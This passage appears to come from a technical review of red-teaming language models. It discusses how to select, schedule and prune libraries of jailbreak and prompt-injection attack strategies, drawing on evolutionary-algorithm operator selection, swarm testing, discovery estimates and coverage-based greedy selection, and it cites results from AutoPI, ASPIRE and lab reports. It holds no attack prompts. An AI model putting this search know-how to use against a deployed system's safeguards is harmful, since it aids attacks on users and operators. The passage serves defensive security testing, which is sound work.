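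Attack strategies can similarly become less promising on a single goal after repeated failures. If a strategy has failed on a goal five times, the goal is probably one that it rarely breaks, so the sixth attempt is less likely to succeed than the strategy's overall record suggests.

di Tollo, Lardeux and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Adaptive Control for Evolutionary Algorithms*, dealt with changing needs by rewarding operators for two things, the quality of the population and its diversity. Their best policy changed the balance during the run. When quality had not improved for 200 steps, it began to favour operators that increased diversity. Rewarding quality alone worked on some problems but failed to find good solutions to many others. An attacker that rewards only high scores from the judge could have the same problem, since it would neglect operators that open up new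 approaches.

### Experiments with larger pools

In *Use of Statistical Outlier Detection Method in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006) tested a pool of ten operators on ten mathematical problems, running each method ten times per problem. Their adaptive methods updated each operator's probability of being selected every 20 generations and kept it at 2 percent or higher. All of these methods did better than a version that used the ten operators at fixed rates. The researchers warned that a minimum probability could reduce performance when there are many operators.

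The fixed-rate version beat a simpler algorithm with two operators on all ten problems, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two were equally good. Extra operators can therefore help even without learning. However, the two-operator version was a standard basic algorithm, and the other eight operators included several well-regarded techniques, so the larger pool probably also contained better operators.

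Whitacre and colleagues also found that rewarding operators for occasional outstanding results worked better than rewarding them for their average. Their method gives a result more credit the less likely it is to have occurred by chance, given how many solutions the operator produced. For example, a result that only one in 100 would match earns a credit of 0.95 if the operator produced five solutions and 0.82 if it produced 20. Rewarding outstanding results suits a search that needs only one success, but in red-teaming it could also reward an operator whose best result was a mistake by the judge.

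di Tollo and colleagues tested whether a learner could cope with a pool made up almost entirely of useless operators. Of the 20 operators in this test, 18 did nothing, one increased diversity and one improved quality. The program, which used probability matching, learned to use mostly the two that worked and switched between them when the researchers changed its goal. Doing nothing always earned a reward of exactly zero, which made the useless operators easy to identify, and runs lasted 100,000 steps by default.

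*DGA2D* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of pool size. Its system uses a language model to write optimisation algorithms by connecting operators and improving their code, with a limit of 500 model calls. The researchers capped the pool at 4, 8, 15 or 20 operators and ran each version ten times on four problems. The table shows how far the solutions fell short of a reference solution, with the standard deviation across runs, so lower numbers are better.

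| Problem | 4 operators | 8 operators | 15 operators | 20 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 16.19 ± 3.42% | 2.07 ± 0.51% | 5.31 ± 1.38% | 1.07 ± 0.39% |
| Job scheduling | 27.01 ± 4.01% | 17.79 ± 2.86% | 12.29 ± 1.71% | 12.34 ± 1.51% |
| Independent sets in graphs | 8.93 ± 1.12% | 7.54 ± 0.73% | 5.50 ± 0.91% | 4.19 ± 0.59% |
| Container loading | 1.61 ± 0.27% | 1.63 ± 0.19% | 1.50 ± 0.12% | 1.41 ± 0.18% |

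Zhao and colleagues warn that too large a pool expands the search space and may add redundant or competing operators, but their results barely support this. The largest pool did best on three problems and matched the pool of 15 on job scheduling, where the difference of 0.05 points is far smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement from 15 to 20 on container loading could also be chance, but the improvement on independent sets is probably real.

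The only clear setback is in vehicle routing, where the pool of 15 operators did worse than the pool of 8 by more than chance would explain. The pool of 20 did best of all, so size alone can't explain this. The pool of 15 may have contained a poor combination of operators that the pool of 20 did not. The experiment stops at 20, so a decline could begin at a larger size.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how a learner can run short of data. The system credits each piece of code based on the piece that ran just before it. This worked better on all four problems than ignoring the order. Using the two previous pieces was worse than using one, and using the whole sequence was worst. A pool of 20 has 400 ordered pairs but 8,000 ordered triples, so the number of results per combination quickly becomes very small. A red-teaming system that learns which strategies work well in succession,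 as DARWIN does, faces the same problem as its library grows.

### When learning adds little

The evidence on learning is less favourable in large neighbourhood search, a family of methods that repeatedly remove part of a solution and rebuild it. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) describes the adaptive version, which has a pool of operators for each step and chooses between them based on their past results.

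In *An Enhanced Large Neighborhood Search Approach for the Capacitated Facility Location Problem* (2026), the adaptive version found no better solutions than the plain one. Adaptive versions that changed their weights slowly did slightly better than those that changed them quickly. The adaptive versions may have been reacting to random variation in the results. *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that the usual adaptive weights have had a limited practical effect, although its purpose is to propose a replacement.

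These results need not conflict with those of Whitacre and colleagues. Learning helps little if all the operators are about equally useful, as Horal and colleagues found when six of their seven attack strategies worked well on the same target. The ship-scheduling program may be another such case. When its developers removed the worst-performing operators one at a time, the results got worse with each removal. An operator that performs poorly on average can still be worth keeping, because it may make an improvement that the others can't.

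### A proof that more operators can help or hurt

*Hyper-heuristics* are programs that choose among simpler search methods, called operators, as they run. The effect of adding operators can be calculated exactly for a problem called LeadingOnes, in which a solution is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. Each operator flips a set number of randomly chosen digits, and the program keeps the new string only if its score is higher.

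To improve the score, an operator must flip the first 0 without flipping any of the 1s before it. If the score is *i*, an operator that flips *m* digits succeeds with probability about (*m*/*n*)(1 − *i*/*n*)^(*m*−1). At the start, flipping three digits is three times as likely to work as flipping one, because it has three chances to hit the first 0. When the score reaches *n*/2, it is only three-quarters as likely, because the extra flips often undo earlier progress. Flipping one digit is best when the score is above *n*/2, flipping two is best between *n*/3 and *n*/2, and flipping more is best below *n*/3.

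The table gives the expected number of steps, calculated for large *n*, as a multiple of *n*². All the figures come from *Simple Hyper-heuristics Control the Neighbourhood Size of Randomised Local Search Optimally* (Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker, 2018), except the one for five operators chosen at random, which follows from the paper's formula.

| Operators available | Chosen at random | Always the best operator for the current score |
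|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flip 1 or 2 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Flip 1, 2 or 3 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Flip 1 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Extra operators speed up a well-informed search but slow down a random one. With five operators, random choice takes almost twice as long as using a single operator throughout, mainly because near the end of the search only one step in five uses the operator that still works. As the set grows, good choices gain less from the added operators, while the loss from random choice increases. Going from three operators to five shortens a well-informed search by less than 3 percent and lengthens a random search by about 40 percent.

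The researchers proved that three simple alternatives take about as long as choosing operators at random: trying them in a shuffled order, trying all of them at each step, and keeping an operator for as long as it succeeds. The third method switches operators after a failure, but a single failure provides almost no information because even the best operator fails almost every time. If *n* is 1,000, for example, flipping one digit works once in 1,000 steps.

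The solution is to give each operator a longer trial, or *learning period*. The program picks an operator at random and drops it only if it goes a fixed number of steps without an improvement. With two operators and a learning period of 5*n* steps, the search takes at most 0.465*n*² steps, fewer than with one operator. With a period of 30*n*, it comes within 0.2 percent of the best possible result. If the period is too long, the program will keep using operators that have stopped being the best choice.

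Flipping one digit takes *n* steps on average to succeed, so a period of 5*n* is five times the expected wait. By the same standard, an attack operator with a 3 percent success rate would need a trial of about 167 attempts. That is more than ContextualJailbreak allows for a whole goal, so a red-teaming search would again have to pool results across goals or use graded scores.

In *Selection Hyper-heuristics Can Automatically Adjust the Learning Period*, Doerr, Oliveto and Warwicker (2026) removed the need to choose a learning period in advance. Their program lengthens the period when an operator fails its trial and shortens it slightly when one passes. They proved that, for any fixed number of these operators and a large enough *n*, the program does better than any comparable search that uses only some of them, even if that search always makes the best choice among them.

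The proof relies on each operator being the best one at some stage. Even so, adding the two-digit operator to a set that already has the one- and three-digit operators saves only about 1.3 percent of the steps. Doerr and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a set of the same size can be faster if it includes operators that flip more digits, so the choice of operators matters as well as their number.

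For a library of attack strategies, the nearest equivalent is a set in which every strategy is the best one for some goals or at some stage of an attack. The theorem would not cover a strategy that is never the best choice, and the search would gain nothing from learning when to use it.

### Testing with random subsets

Another way software testers use a large set of options is to switch off a random selection for each test. Groce and colleagues introduced this method, called *swarm testing*, in 2012. Researchers have used it to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. A generator writes random programs for the compiler to translate, and each language feature, such as arrays or pointers, has an even chance of being allowed in a given program.

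Swarm testing leaves some features out of each test program. According to *K-CONFIG* (2019), it covered more of the compiler's code and found more crash bugs than the default settings of Csmith, a widely used generator of C programs. Removing features can help because one feature may undo the conditions that another needs to cause a failure, or just take up space in the test.

Suppose a program stores items in a stack and crashes when the stack holds 30. Each test makes 100 random calls that either add or remove an item. If both calls are equally likely, the additions and removals mostly cancel out, and only about one test in 225 causes a crash. In swarm testing, a coin toss decides whether each type of call is available in a given test. A quarter of the tests can then only add items, and all of those crash. Swarm testing therefore finds the bug more than 50 times as often, even though half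 of its tests can't add anything.

*Bounded Model Checking and Feature Omission Diversity* (2016) reports a similar result with a model checker, a tool that searches systematically for behaviour that violates a rule. Leaving out one feature of a small stack program let the tool find an overflow up to 71 percent faster. The paper argues that this works because a small part of a program's behaviour is enough to trigger most faults.

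Swarm testing is less suitable for faults that need many features at once. If a fault requires *a* features and is suppressed by *b* others, a random selection includes all the required features and none of the suppressors with probability 1/2^(*a*+*b*). With three required features and two suppressors, this probability is 1 in 32, so 100 selections have a 96 percent chance of including a suitable one. With ten required features and no suppressors, that chance falls to about 9 percent, and a test with every feature enabled would be a better choice.

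Attack strategies can suppress each other when the attacker combines several in one attempt, as WildTeaming does. In most other systems, each attempt uses one strategy, so the others can interfere only by using up attempts or changing the examples that the attacker sees. Drawing a random subset of strategies can still help if success takes several steps. If a search picks one of ten operators at random at each step, the chance of using a particular one three times in a row is one in 1,000. If the search first draws five of the ten at random for the goal and picks only from those, the chance rises to one in 250. The chance of using three different operators in a particular order falls from one in 1,000 to one in 1,500. Drawing subsets therefore makes a search more likely to persist with one approach, and different goals still get different approaches.

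Random selection can also be combined with past results. *Configuring Test Generators using Bug Reports* (2020) compared swarm testing of the GCC compiler with a method that chose features according to which had appeared in earlier bug reports. The method based on bug reports generally found more failures and covered more code. But each method found seven distinct bugs, and only four were the same, so the two together found ten, three more than either found alone.

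### Estimating what testing has missed

The overlap between two methods also gives a rough estimate of how many bugs neither has found. The method based on bug reports found four of the seven bugs that swarm testing found. If it also found four-sevenths of all the bugs, there would be about 12 in total, and two would still be undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if some bugs are hard for both methods to find, which is likely here.

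Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes, raises the same question on a larger scale. Fuzzers create new inputs by mutating old ones, so they also need to schedule their operators, that is, decide how often to use each type of mutation. MOPT, a scheduler from 2019, bases this on how many interesting inputs each operator has produced. But even a well-scheduled fuzzer eventually stops finding anything new, and the tester has to decide whether to continue.

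Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as discovering species. A species can be any category of program behaviour, such as a path through the code or a type of crash. The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next input will reveal a species the tester hasn't seen. It measures the remaining risk even if no test has caused a crash yet, because an input that causes a new type of failure would count as a discovery.

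Testers can estimate this probability with the Good-Turing method described earlier, which uses the number of species seen exactly once. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. Böhme warns that the time since the last discovery is a very unreliable guide. With a discovery probability of 1 percent, for example, 37 percent of runs of 100 inputs would find nothing new.

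*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to extend the method to estimate the total number of species and predict how many new species further inputs would reveal. Suppose 500 red-teaming attempts produce 18 kinds of failure, nine seen once and four seen twice. The discovery probability is 9/500, or 1.8 percent. A standard ecological estimate of the number of unseen kinds is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. That gives 81/8, or about 10 unseen kinds, so the tester has probably found 18 of about 28. Another 500 attempts should reveal about six more and reduce the discovery probability to about 0.7 percent.

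These estimates apply only to failures that the current search can reach. A library with one strategy may soon stop finding new failures and have a discovery probability near zero, even though a second strategy would reveal many more. A low estimate is a reason to add new strategies or stop testing, but not evidence that the target is safe.

The estimates also assume that the search keeps generating attempts in the same way. A bandit that concentrates on one subject will find the same failures repeatedly, which makes the search look more complete than it is. To avoid this, a tester could reserve some attempts for random choice and calculate the estimate from those alone.

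### How testing language models is different

Any search is subject to the arithmetic of minimum probabilities and needs enough trials to tell operators apart. But attempts on a language model are much more expensive than steps in an optimisation problem. At the 6.7 cents per attack that *AMT-X* reported, a run of 100,000 steps, the default in di Tollo and colleagues' experiments, would cost $6,700. For a red-teamer who can afford only a few hundred attempts, extra strategies are mostly a burden, as extra operators are for a hyper-heuristic with too short a learning period.

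Feedback is also less reliable in red-teaming. An optimisation program can calculate a solution's score exactly, and a compiler crash is usually unmistakable. A red-teaming judge that mistakes 1 percent of harmless replies for successful attacks makes a useless strategy appear to succeed 1 percent of the time. Suppose a library has 18 useless strategies and two that succeed 3 percent of the time. With no minimum selection probability, probability matching would eventually stop using the 18 if the judge were perfect, but with this judge it would keep giving them about 69 percent of the attempts.

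False successes can also distort the discovery estimates, because dissimilar mistakes by the judge look like rare kinds of failure. If the judge added five such mistakes to the earlier example, each seen once, the estimated number of unseen kinds would rise from about 10 to about 24. A person could correct most of this error by checking the 14 failures seen only once.

The hardest difference to deal with is that strategies overlap in meaning. Flipping one digit and flipping two are clearly different operators, but two strategies with different names may lead the attacker to write almost the same text. If a tester has five strategies and adds four paraphrases of the first, the library nearly doubles in size without letting the search do anything new. A random search will then spend five-ninths of its attempts on one idea, and probability matching will give that idea five minimum shares instead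 of one.

Kinds of failure overlap in the same way. Compiler testers can often tell bugs apart by their error messages or by the changes that fix them, but Shelar and Desell found that the number of groups of attacks depends heavily on the grouping method. Broader groups leave fewer kinds that appear only once, so the same test can look nearly complete or barely begun depending on how attacks are grouped. Testers should therefore choose the grouping rule before the test and use it for every library they compare.

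## Choosing a set of strategies for coverage

After deciding how to count failures, a tester has to choose which strategies to run. One approach is to put some strategies in an active set that gets attempts in every test, keep others in a reserve that gets only occasional attempts, and delete the rest. Where each strategy belongs depends on the budget, the purpose of the test and what the other strategies already achieve.

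### Selection by marginal gain

Suppose a test has 100 goals and the budget allows two strategies. Strategy A breaks 60 of the goals. Strategy B breaks 55, all of which A also breaks. Strategy C breaks 15, including 12 that A can't break. A tester who ranks strategies by ASR, here the share of goals broken, picks A and B, which together break 60 goals.

The alternative is to rank strategies by *marginal gain*, the number of goals each would add to those already broken. A comes first with 60. B would then add none and C would add 12, so the tester picks A and C and breaks 72 goals.

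Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credited an operator when it was the first of their nine to bring a goal to a given score, rather than ranking operators by marginal gain. This credit partly measures speed, because an operator can come first on many goals that another would have broken a few attempts later. Two near-identical operators also split the credit, so both can look weak even if the search needs one of them.

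### When greedy selection works

Marginal gain is useful because coverage usually has diminishing returns. Let *f*(*S*) be the number of goals that a set of strategies *S* breaks. The function is *submodular* if, whenever *T* contains everything in *S* and *x* is in neither,

*f*(*S* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*T*)

If we measure a set of strategies by how many goals it breaks, a new strategy never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. This is because the larger set has already broken at least as many of the goals that the new strategy can break.

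*Anchored Scenario Coverage for Failure-Aware First-Hit Batch Inverse Design* (2026), a paper on choosing batches of candidate designs, proves that the same is true of the probability of at least one success, given any fixed table of success rates. If strategies succeed or fail independently on a given goal, a strategy that works on it half the time adds 50 percentage points when nothing else works, but only 5 points when the active set already succeeds 90 percent of the time.

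Greedy selection adds the strategy that increases coverage the most, recalculates the gains and repeats until it has *k* strategies. If the coverage function *f* is submodular, equals zero for the empty set and never decreases when a strategy is added, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage for *k* strategies.

The proof starts from the fact that adding every strategy from the best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those *k* strategies must close at least 1/*k* of the gap, and the strategy that greedy selection picks closes at least as much. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best possible coverage, which is always less than 1/e. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 75 percent of the best possible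 coverage with two strategies and 65 percent with ten.

Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose strategies D and E each break 50 goals with no overlap, and A breaks 60 goals, 30 from each of those sets. If two strategies are chosen, greedy selection starts with A and ends with 80 goals, while D and E together would break all 100.

The guarantee also requires accurate marginal gains and a limit on the number of strategies. Red-teaming commonly involves noisy estimates, unequal costs and candidates whose results depend on what ran before, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not automatically extend to these cases.

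Another condition is that adding a strategy never lowers coverage. Dilution can break it, because a weak strategy added to a random search takes attempts away from stronger ones. A tester can avoid this by giving each strategy a fixed number of attempts. With 100 attempts per goal and 20 per strategy, the active set can hold five strategies.

The assumption of diminishing returns also fails when strategies work only in combination. Each operator in the earlier two-step goal would have zero marginal gain on its own, so greedy selection might leave out both. Counting partial progress or testing promising pairs would reveal their value.

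### Choosing 50 goals from 278

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used greedy selection to choose their goals but not their operators. Running every attack on all 278 HarmBench goals in their pool would have taken several days of GPU time per configuration, so they looked for 50 goals that would represent the rest.

They converted each goal into a vector that represents its meaning. To score a subset, they measured how similar each of the 278 goals was to the closest goal in the subset, then added up the results. This submodular objective is called *facility location*, after the problem of placing warehouses near customers. They fixed the number of goals to select from each of five harm categories and ran greedy selection separately within each category.

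Greedy selection chose a subset with a coverage score of 0.629 in less than a hundredth of a second. An exact solver reached 0.631, and random selection scored about 0.57, so the greedy result was 11 percent better than random. Greedy selection also represented the most isolated goal better than the exact solver did, because the exact solver maximised only the total. One of the ten methods compared was designed to pick dissimilar goals, and it produced a more diverse subset but no better coverage. A library of the most unusual strategies might likewise be a poor choice.

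The calculation uses no attack results, and two goals with similar meanings may differ greatly in difficulty. A high score therefore shows that the 50 goals represent the subjects in the pool, but not necessarily its weaknesses. A simple average over the 50 can also differ from the success rate on all 278, because one chosen goal may represent ten others while another represents two. Weighting each goal by the number it represents would correct part of the difference.

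### The data needed for strategies

To choose strategies in the same way, a tester needs a table showing how often each one succeeds on each goal against the current target. Similarity between descriptions is a poor substitute, because strategies that look nothing alike may succeed on the same goals, as A and B could in the example. Trying each of 30 strategies five times on each of 100 goals takes 15,000 attempts, or about $1,000 at the price *AMT-X* reported. Shukla and colleagues' existing records would also work, though they hold only one result for each combination of jailbreak and request.

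Judge mistakes are especially harmful when choosing strategies for coverage, because true successes are rare on the 28 goals that remain after A and C have broken 72. If the judge wrongly passes 1 percent of harmless replies, a useless strategy with five attempts at each remaining goal would appear to break 1.4 of them on average. Among 20 useless strategies, the chance that at least one would appear to break four or more is about 60 percent. A person should therefore read every reported success on a goal that no other strategy has broken. The tester should also measure the final set on new goals, since selection favours strategies that happened to suit the old ones.

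### How the purpose changes the choice

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of red-teaming. A tester looking for risks needs coverage, a developer collecting training data needs diversity, and someone estimating how often a product will misbehave needs attacks that resemble real requests. The paper concludes from its experiments that, on a fixed budget, improving coverage, diversity or realism often worsens one of the others.

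Whether strategy B belongs in the active set depends on the purpose of the testing. B breaks no goals that A doesn't already break, so a tester who only wants to know which goals are breakable can keep it in reserve. A developer collecting training data may want to include it, because a model that has learned to resist A might still be vulnerable to B.

For a risk estimate, B's importance depends on how often real attackers use it. Suppose they use A 50 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 10 percent, and each strategy always works on the goals it can break. On average, 53.5 percent of attempts then succeed, while an attacker who tries all three strategies breaks 72 percent of goals. Both figures are correct, but a tester who removed B as redundant would have no data for 40 percent of the attempts in the first estimate.

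In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) show how much the choice of search depends on the purpose. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and classified successful attacks using a taxonomy of 34 techniques. One search repeatedly refined a strong existing attack, while the other tried every part of the taxonomy and then refined the attempts that failed. The table gives the results against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on the AgentDojo benchmark.

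| Search | Maximum attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining one attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| Trying the whole taxonomy | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Both searches | 1,130 | 70.6% | 32 |

The taxonomy search added only 2.4 percentage points to the share of scenarios the refining search had already broken. It raised the number of techniques from 20 to 32, so it is more useful to someone collecting varied attacks. The difference in budgets hardly matters, since the refining search had already broken 67.0 percent of scenarios after 529 attempts.

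Concentrating on one attack works only if that attack is strong. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, the same starting attack broke none of the 41 scenarios. After 529 attempts, the search that refined this attack had broken 12 scenarios, and the taxonomy search had broken 14. The difference could be chance, but the refining search had clearly lost its large advantage.

#### Finding failures

Marginal gain in goals is the right measure for a tester who wants to find as many breakable goals as possible. A tester who only needs to prove that the target can fail should start with the strategy that has the highest success rate and stop at the first confirmed success.

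Hu and colleagues use a stricter measure of coverage. They cross 14 safety policies with eight languages to make 112 combinations, and count a combination as covered if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated attacks succeed and differ enough in wording. This measure is good for comparing attackers or targets, but an uncovered combination is not necessarily safe, because it could still have 900 different successful attacks.

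#### Collecting attacks for training

A simple way to reward variety is to score a set by taking the square root of each technique's example count and adding the results. A hundred examples of one technique then score 10, while ten examples of each of ten techniques score about 32. This measure is also submodular, so greedy selection still works.

Some evidence suggests that narrow training data can make a model worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers added generated attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a model's training data. The success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. They also cite a report by Anthropic that training models to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted.

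But more varied attacks don't guarantee better training. Shihab and Afrin's more varied archive was no better for repairing a model than attacks from random search. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on their own attacks, so it is unknown whether those 12 extra techniques would help in training.

#### Estimating risk

The best strategies for finding failures can give a misleading estimate of everyday risk, because most users don't attack a model systematically. Hu and colleagues use a language model trained on real user prompts to measure how closely generated attacks resemble them. This helps a tester judge whether the wording is realistic, but the tester still needs evidence of how often people use each strategy.

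Estimates for determined attackers have the opposite problem, because omitting the target's worst weakness makes the target look too safe. Even an attacker that can use every technique may fail to exploit the best one. Damianakis and Psounis describe a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts, while an attacker restricted to one technique broke 64 percent.

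Dilution would produce that gap, although the restricted attacker may also have had better instructions for using its technique. A risk estimate should therefore include separate runs with each of the strongest strategies and one in which the attacker chooses freely.

### Managing the active set and the reserve

A tester looking for failures can reasonably keep a strategy active if it achieves goals on the current target that the other active strategies don't, and hold it in reserve if it has worked elsewhere or differs clearly from the active ones. The tester can safely delete near-copies, but has little reason to delete a strategy only because it has failed so far, since storing it takes almost no space.

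**Testing before admission.** A minimum success rate, such as the one DARWIN uses, keeps out weak strategies but can also reject specialists. If strategies had to break at least three of ten randomly chosen goals, C would pass only 17 percent of the time, while B would usually pass. A better test uses goals that the active set can't break. C breaks 12 of the 40 goals that A leaves unbroken, so if ten of those 40 were chosen at random, C would break at least one more than 98 percent of the time. This test also needs only ten goals, but the tester must first find out which goals remain unbroken.

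A tester can find duplicate strategies by comparing every pair of descriptions. A library of 200 has 19,900 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. The harder part is choosing how similar two strategies must be before the tester merges them. Hu and colleagues treat two attacks as duplicates if they share too many pairs of adjacent words. This rule catches minor edits but misses paraphrases. Strategies that succeed on the same goals by different means should stay separate, because a defence may stop one and not the other.

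A red-teaming system can guarantee each strategy a minimum share of attempts. When ContextualJailbreak chooses among earlier attempts, it reserves 10 percent of its choices for exploration and divides them equally among groups of attempts with the same score. A similar rule for a library of 50 strategies would give each one at least 0.2 percent of attempts, or about 20 in a test of 100 goals with 100 attempts each. A strategy that works 15 percent of the time would then have a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

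*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that a search will eventually succeed if its chance of success on the next attempt never drops below some fixed positive value, however many attempts have failed. The attempts need not be independent. But success can take a very long time. If the only useful strategy gets 0.2 percent of attempts and works 5 percent of the time, the search needs about 6,900 attempts at that goal for an even chance of success. Varied results cannot replace a minimum chance of success, because greater diversity in the attacks found so far does not establish that the search will keep discovering failures (*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, 2026).

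**Rotating subsets.** A tester can also add a few reserve strategies to each test, much as swarm testing enables different features in different runs. With 45 in reserve and five per test, a fixed rotation uses every strategy once in nine tests. If the tester instead draws five at random each time, any given strategy has about a 35 percent chance of going unused in nine tests. Rotation makes successive tests harder to compare, so the tester should report the active set's results separately.

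**Retesting after a change.** A new defence can change how all the attacks in a library rank, as LlamaGuard did on GPT-5.2. If a tester is using five of 30 attacks, trying the other 25 on ten goals each takes 250 runs, or about $17 at *AMT-X*'s price. An attack that now works on 20 percent of goals would have an 11 percent chance of failing on all ten. Trying each attack on 50 goals would almost eliminate that risk and cost about $84.

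Retraining the target is also a reason to retest it. Under Shihab and Afrin's safety bound, the worst failure remaining after a repair can be as severe as the worst unrepaired one plus any damage the repair does elsewhere. Anthropic's experience with pasted text shows that such damage can happen in practice.

### Rare and severe failures

The greatest danger of pruning is that a strategy with very low average success may be the only one that causes the worst failure. For example, a strategy might never work on 99 of 100 goals but succeed 5 percent of the time on the last, which is the most dangerous. A trial on ten random goals would probably not include that goal. Even if it did, 20 attempts at the goal would all fail 36 percent of the time.

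Severity weights solve part of this problem. If the dangerous goal counts as much as 20 ordinary ones, R has a larger marginal gain than C. Weighted coverage is still submodular, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee. But the tester has to set the weights before seeing the results and make enough attempts to discover that R works at all.

Keeping R active alongside all the other strategies gives little protection. If 50 strategies share 100 attempts at each goal, R gets two attempts at the dangerous goal and has about a 10 percent chance of breaking it. Reserving a separate set of attempts for severe goals would work better. If each of the 50 strategies gets 20 attempts at each of ten severe goals, R's chance rises to 64 percent. This takes 10,000 attempts, the same as 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. Pruning the active set for ordinary goals is one way to free up these attempts.

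This answer covers only the severe failures that somebody thought to include as goals, and no rule for choosing strategies can protect against a danger that the test doesn't measure. That is one reason to keep unsuccessful strategies in reserve instead of deleting them. Another is that 20 failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

### What laboratories say about coverage

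Google DeepMind (2025) said it automated its search for prompt-injection weaknesses because finding them manually was slow and inefficient. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes using several automated attack methods and tracking the results as its defences improve. Attacks that adapt to the target matter because a defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still be vulnerable. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. In its 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

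Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that strong attackers "should not collapse to a single style of attack". In early experiments, an attacker trained against one defending model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders encouraged it to search for weaknesses specific to each. When the team replayed attacks designed for one of nine defenders against the other eight, many failed.

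Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the final attacker's attacks by inspection, without a coverage score. They acknowledged that people may find kinds of attack that it doesn't consider. When OpenAI announced the system, it said that human exercises could not supply enough varied attacks for training, but that it would continue to use human and outside testers.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google Cloud researchers, counts a distinct vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, an attack method and the place where the agent encounters the attack. The system it describes reached 98.4 percent of the agents' tools and all of the environments, and about half of its tests succeeded. The system keeps a map that separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failures and untested combinations, and it does not treat a failed attempt as proof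 of security.

Comparing searches by the number of distinct vulnerabilities they find, rather than by success rate, can change which looks best. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded in more tests than one that only explored (45.5 versus 40.0 percent) but found fewer vulnerabilities (24 versus 81). They also report that three defences removed between 7 and 19 percent of the vulnerabilities, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

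Comparing coverage between laboratories requires shared categories. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for finding new techniques but has not published its categories or any coverage figures. NIST, the US standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in 2025. The categories in its list of prompting techniques overlap, so one attack could count more than once.

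Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every evaluation report the techniques it tried and the results for each class of technique, as well as the success rate. They have an interest in their own taxonomy becoming the standard, and measuring coverage with it favours their system, which uses it to write attacks. On AgentDojo, their system's attacks covered 31 techniques, and those of the best competing system, PIMiner, covered 22. When the comparison used an equal number of successes from each system, the lead shrank to 22.9 against 20.4. PIMiner was level on one measure of difference in meaning and ahead on another, neither of which uses the taxonomy. A tester should therefore check an attacker's coverage with at least one set of categories that wasn't used to generate its attacks.
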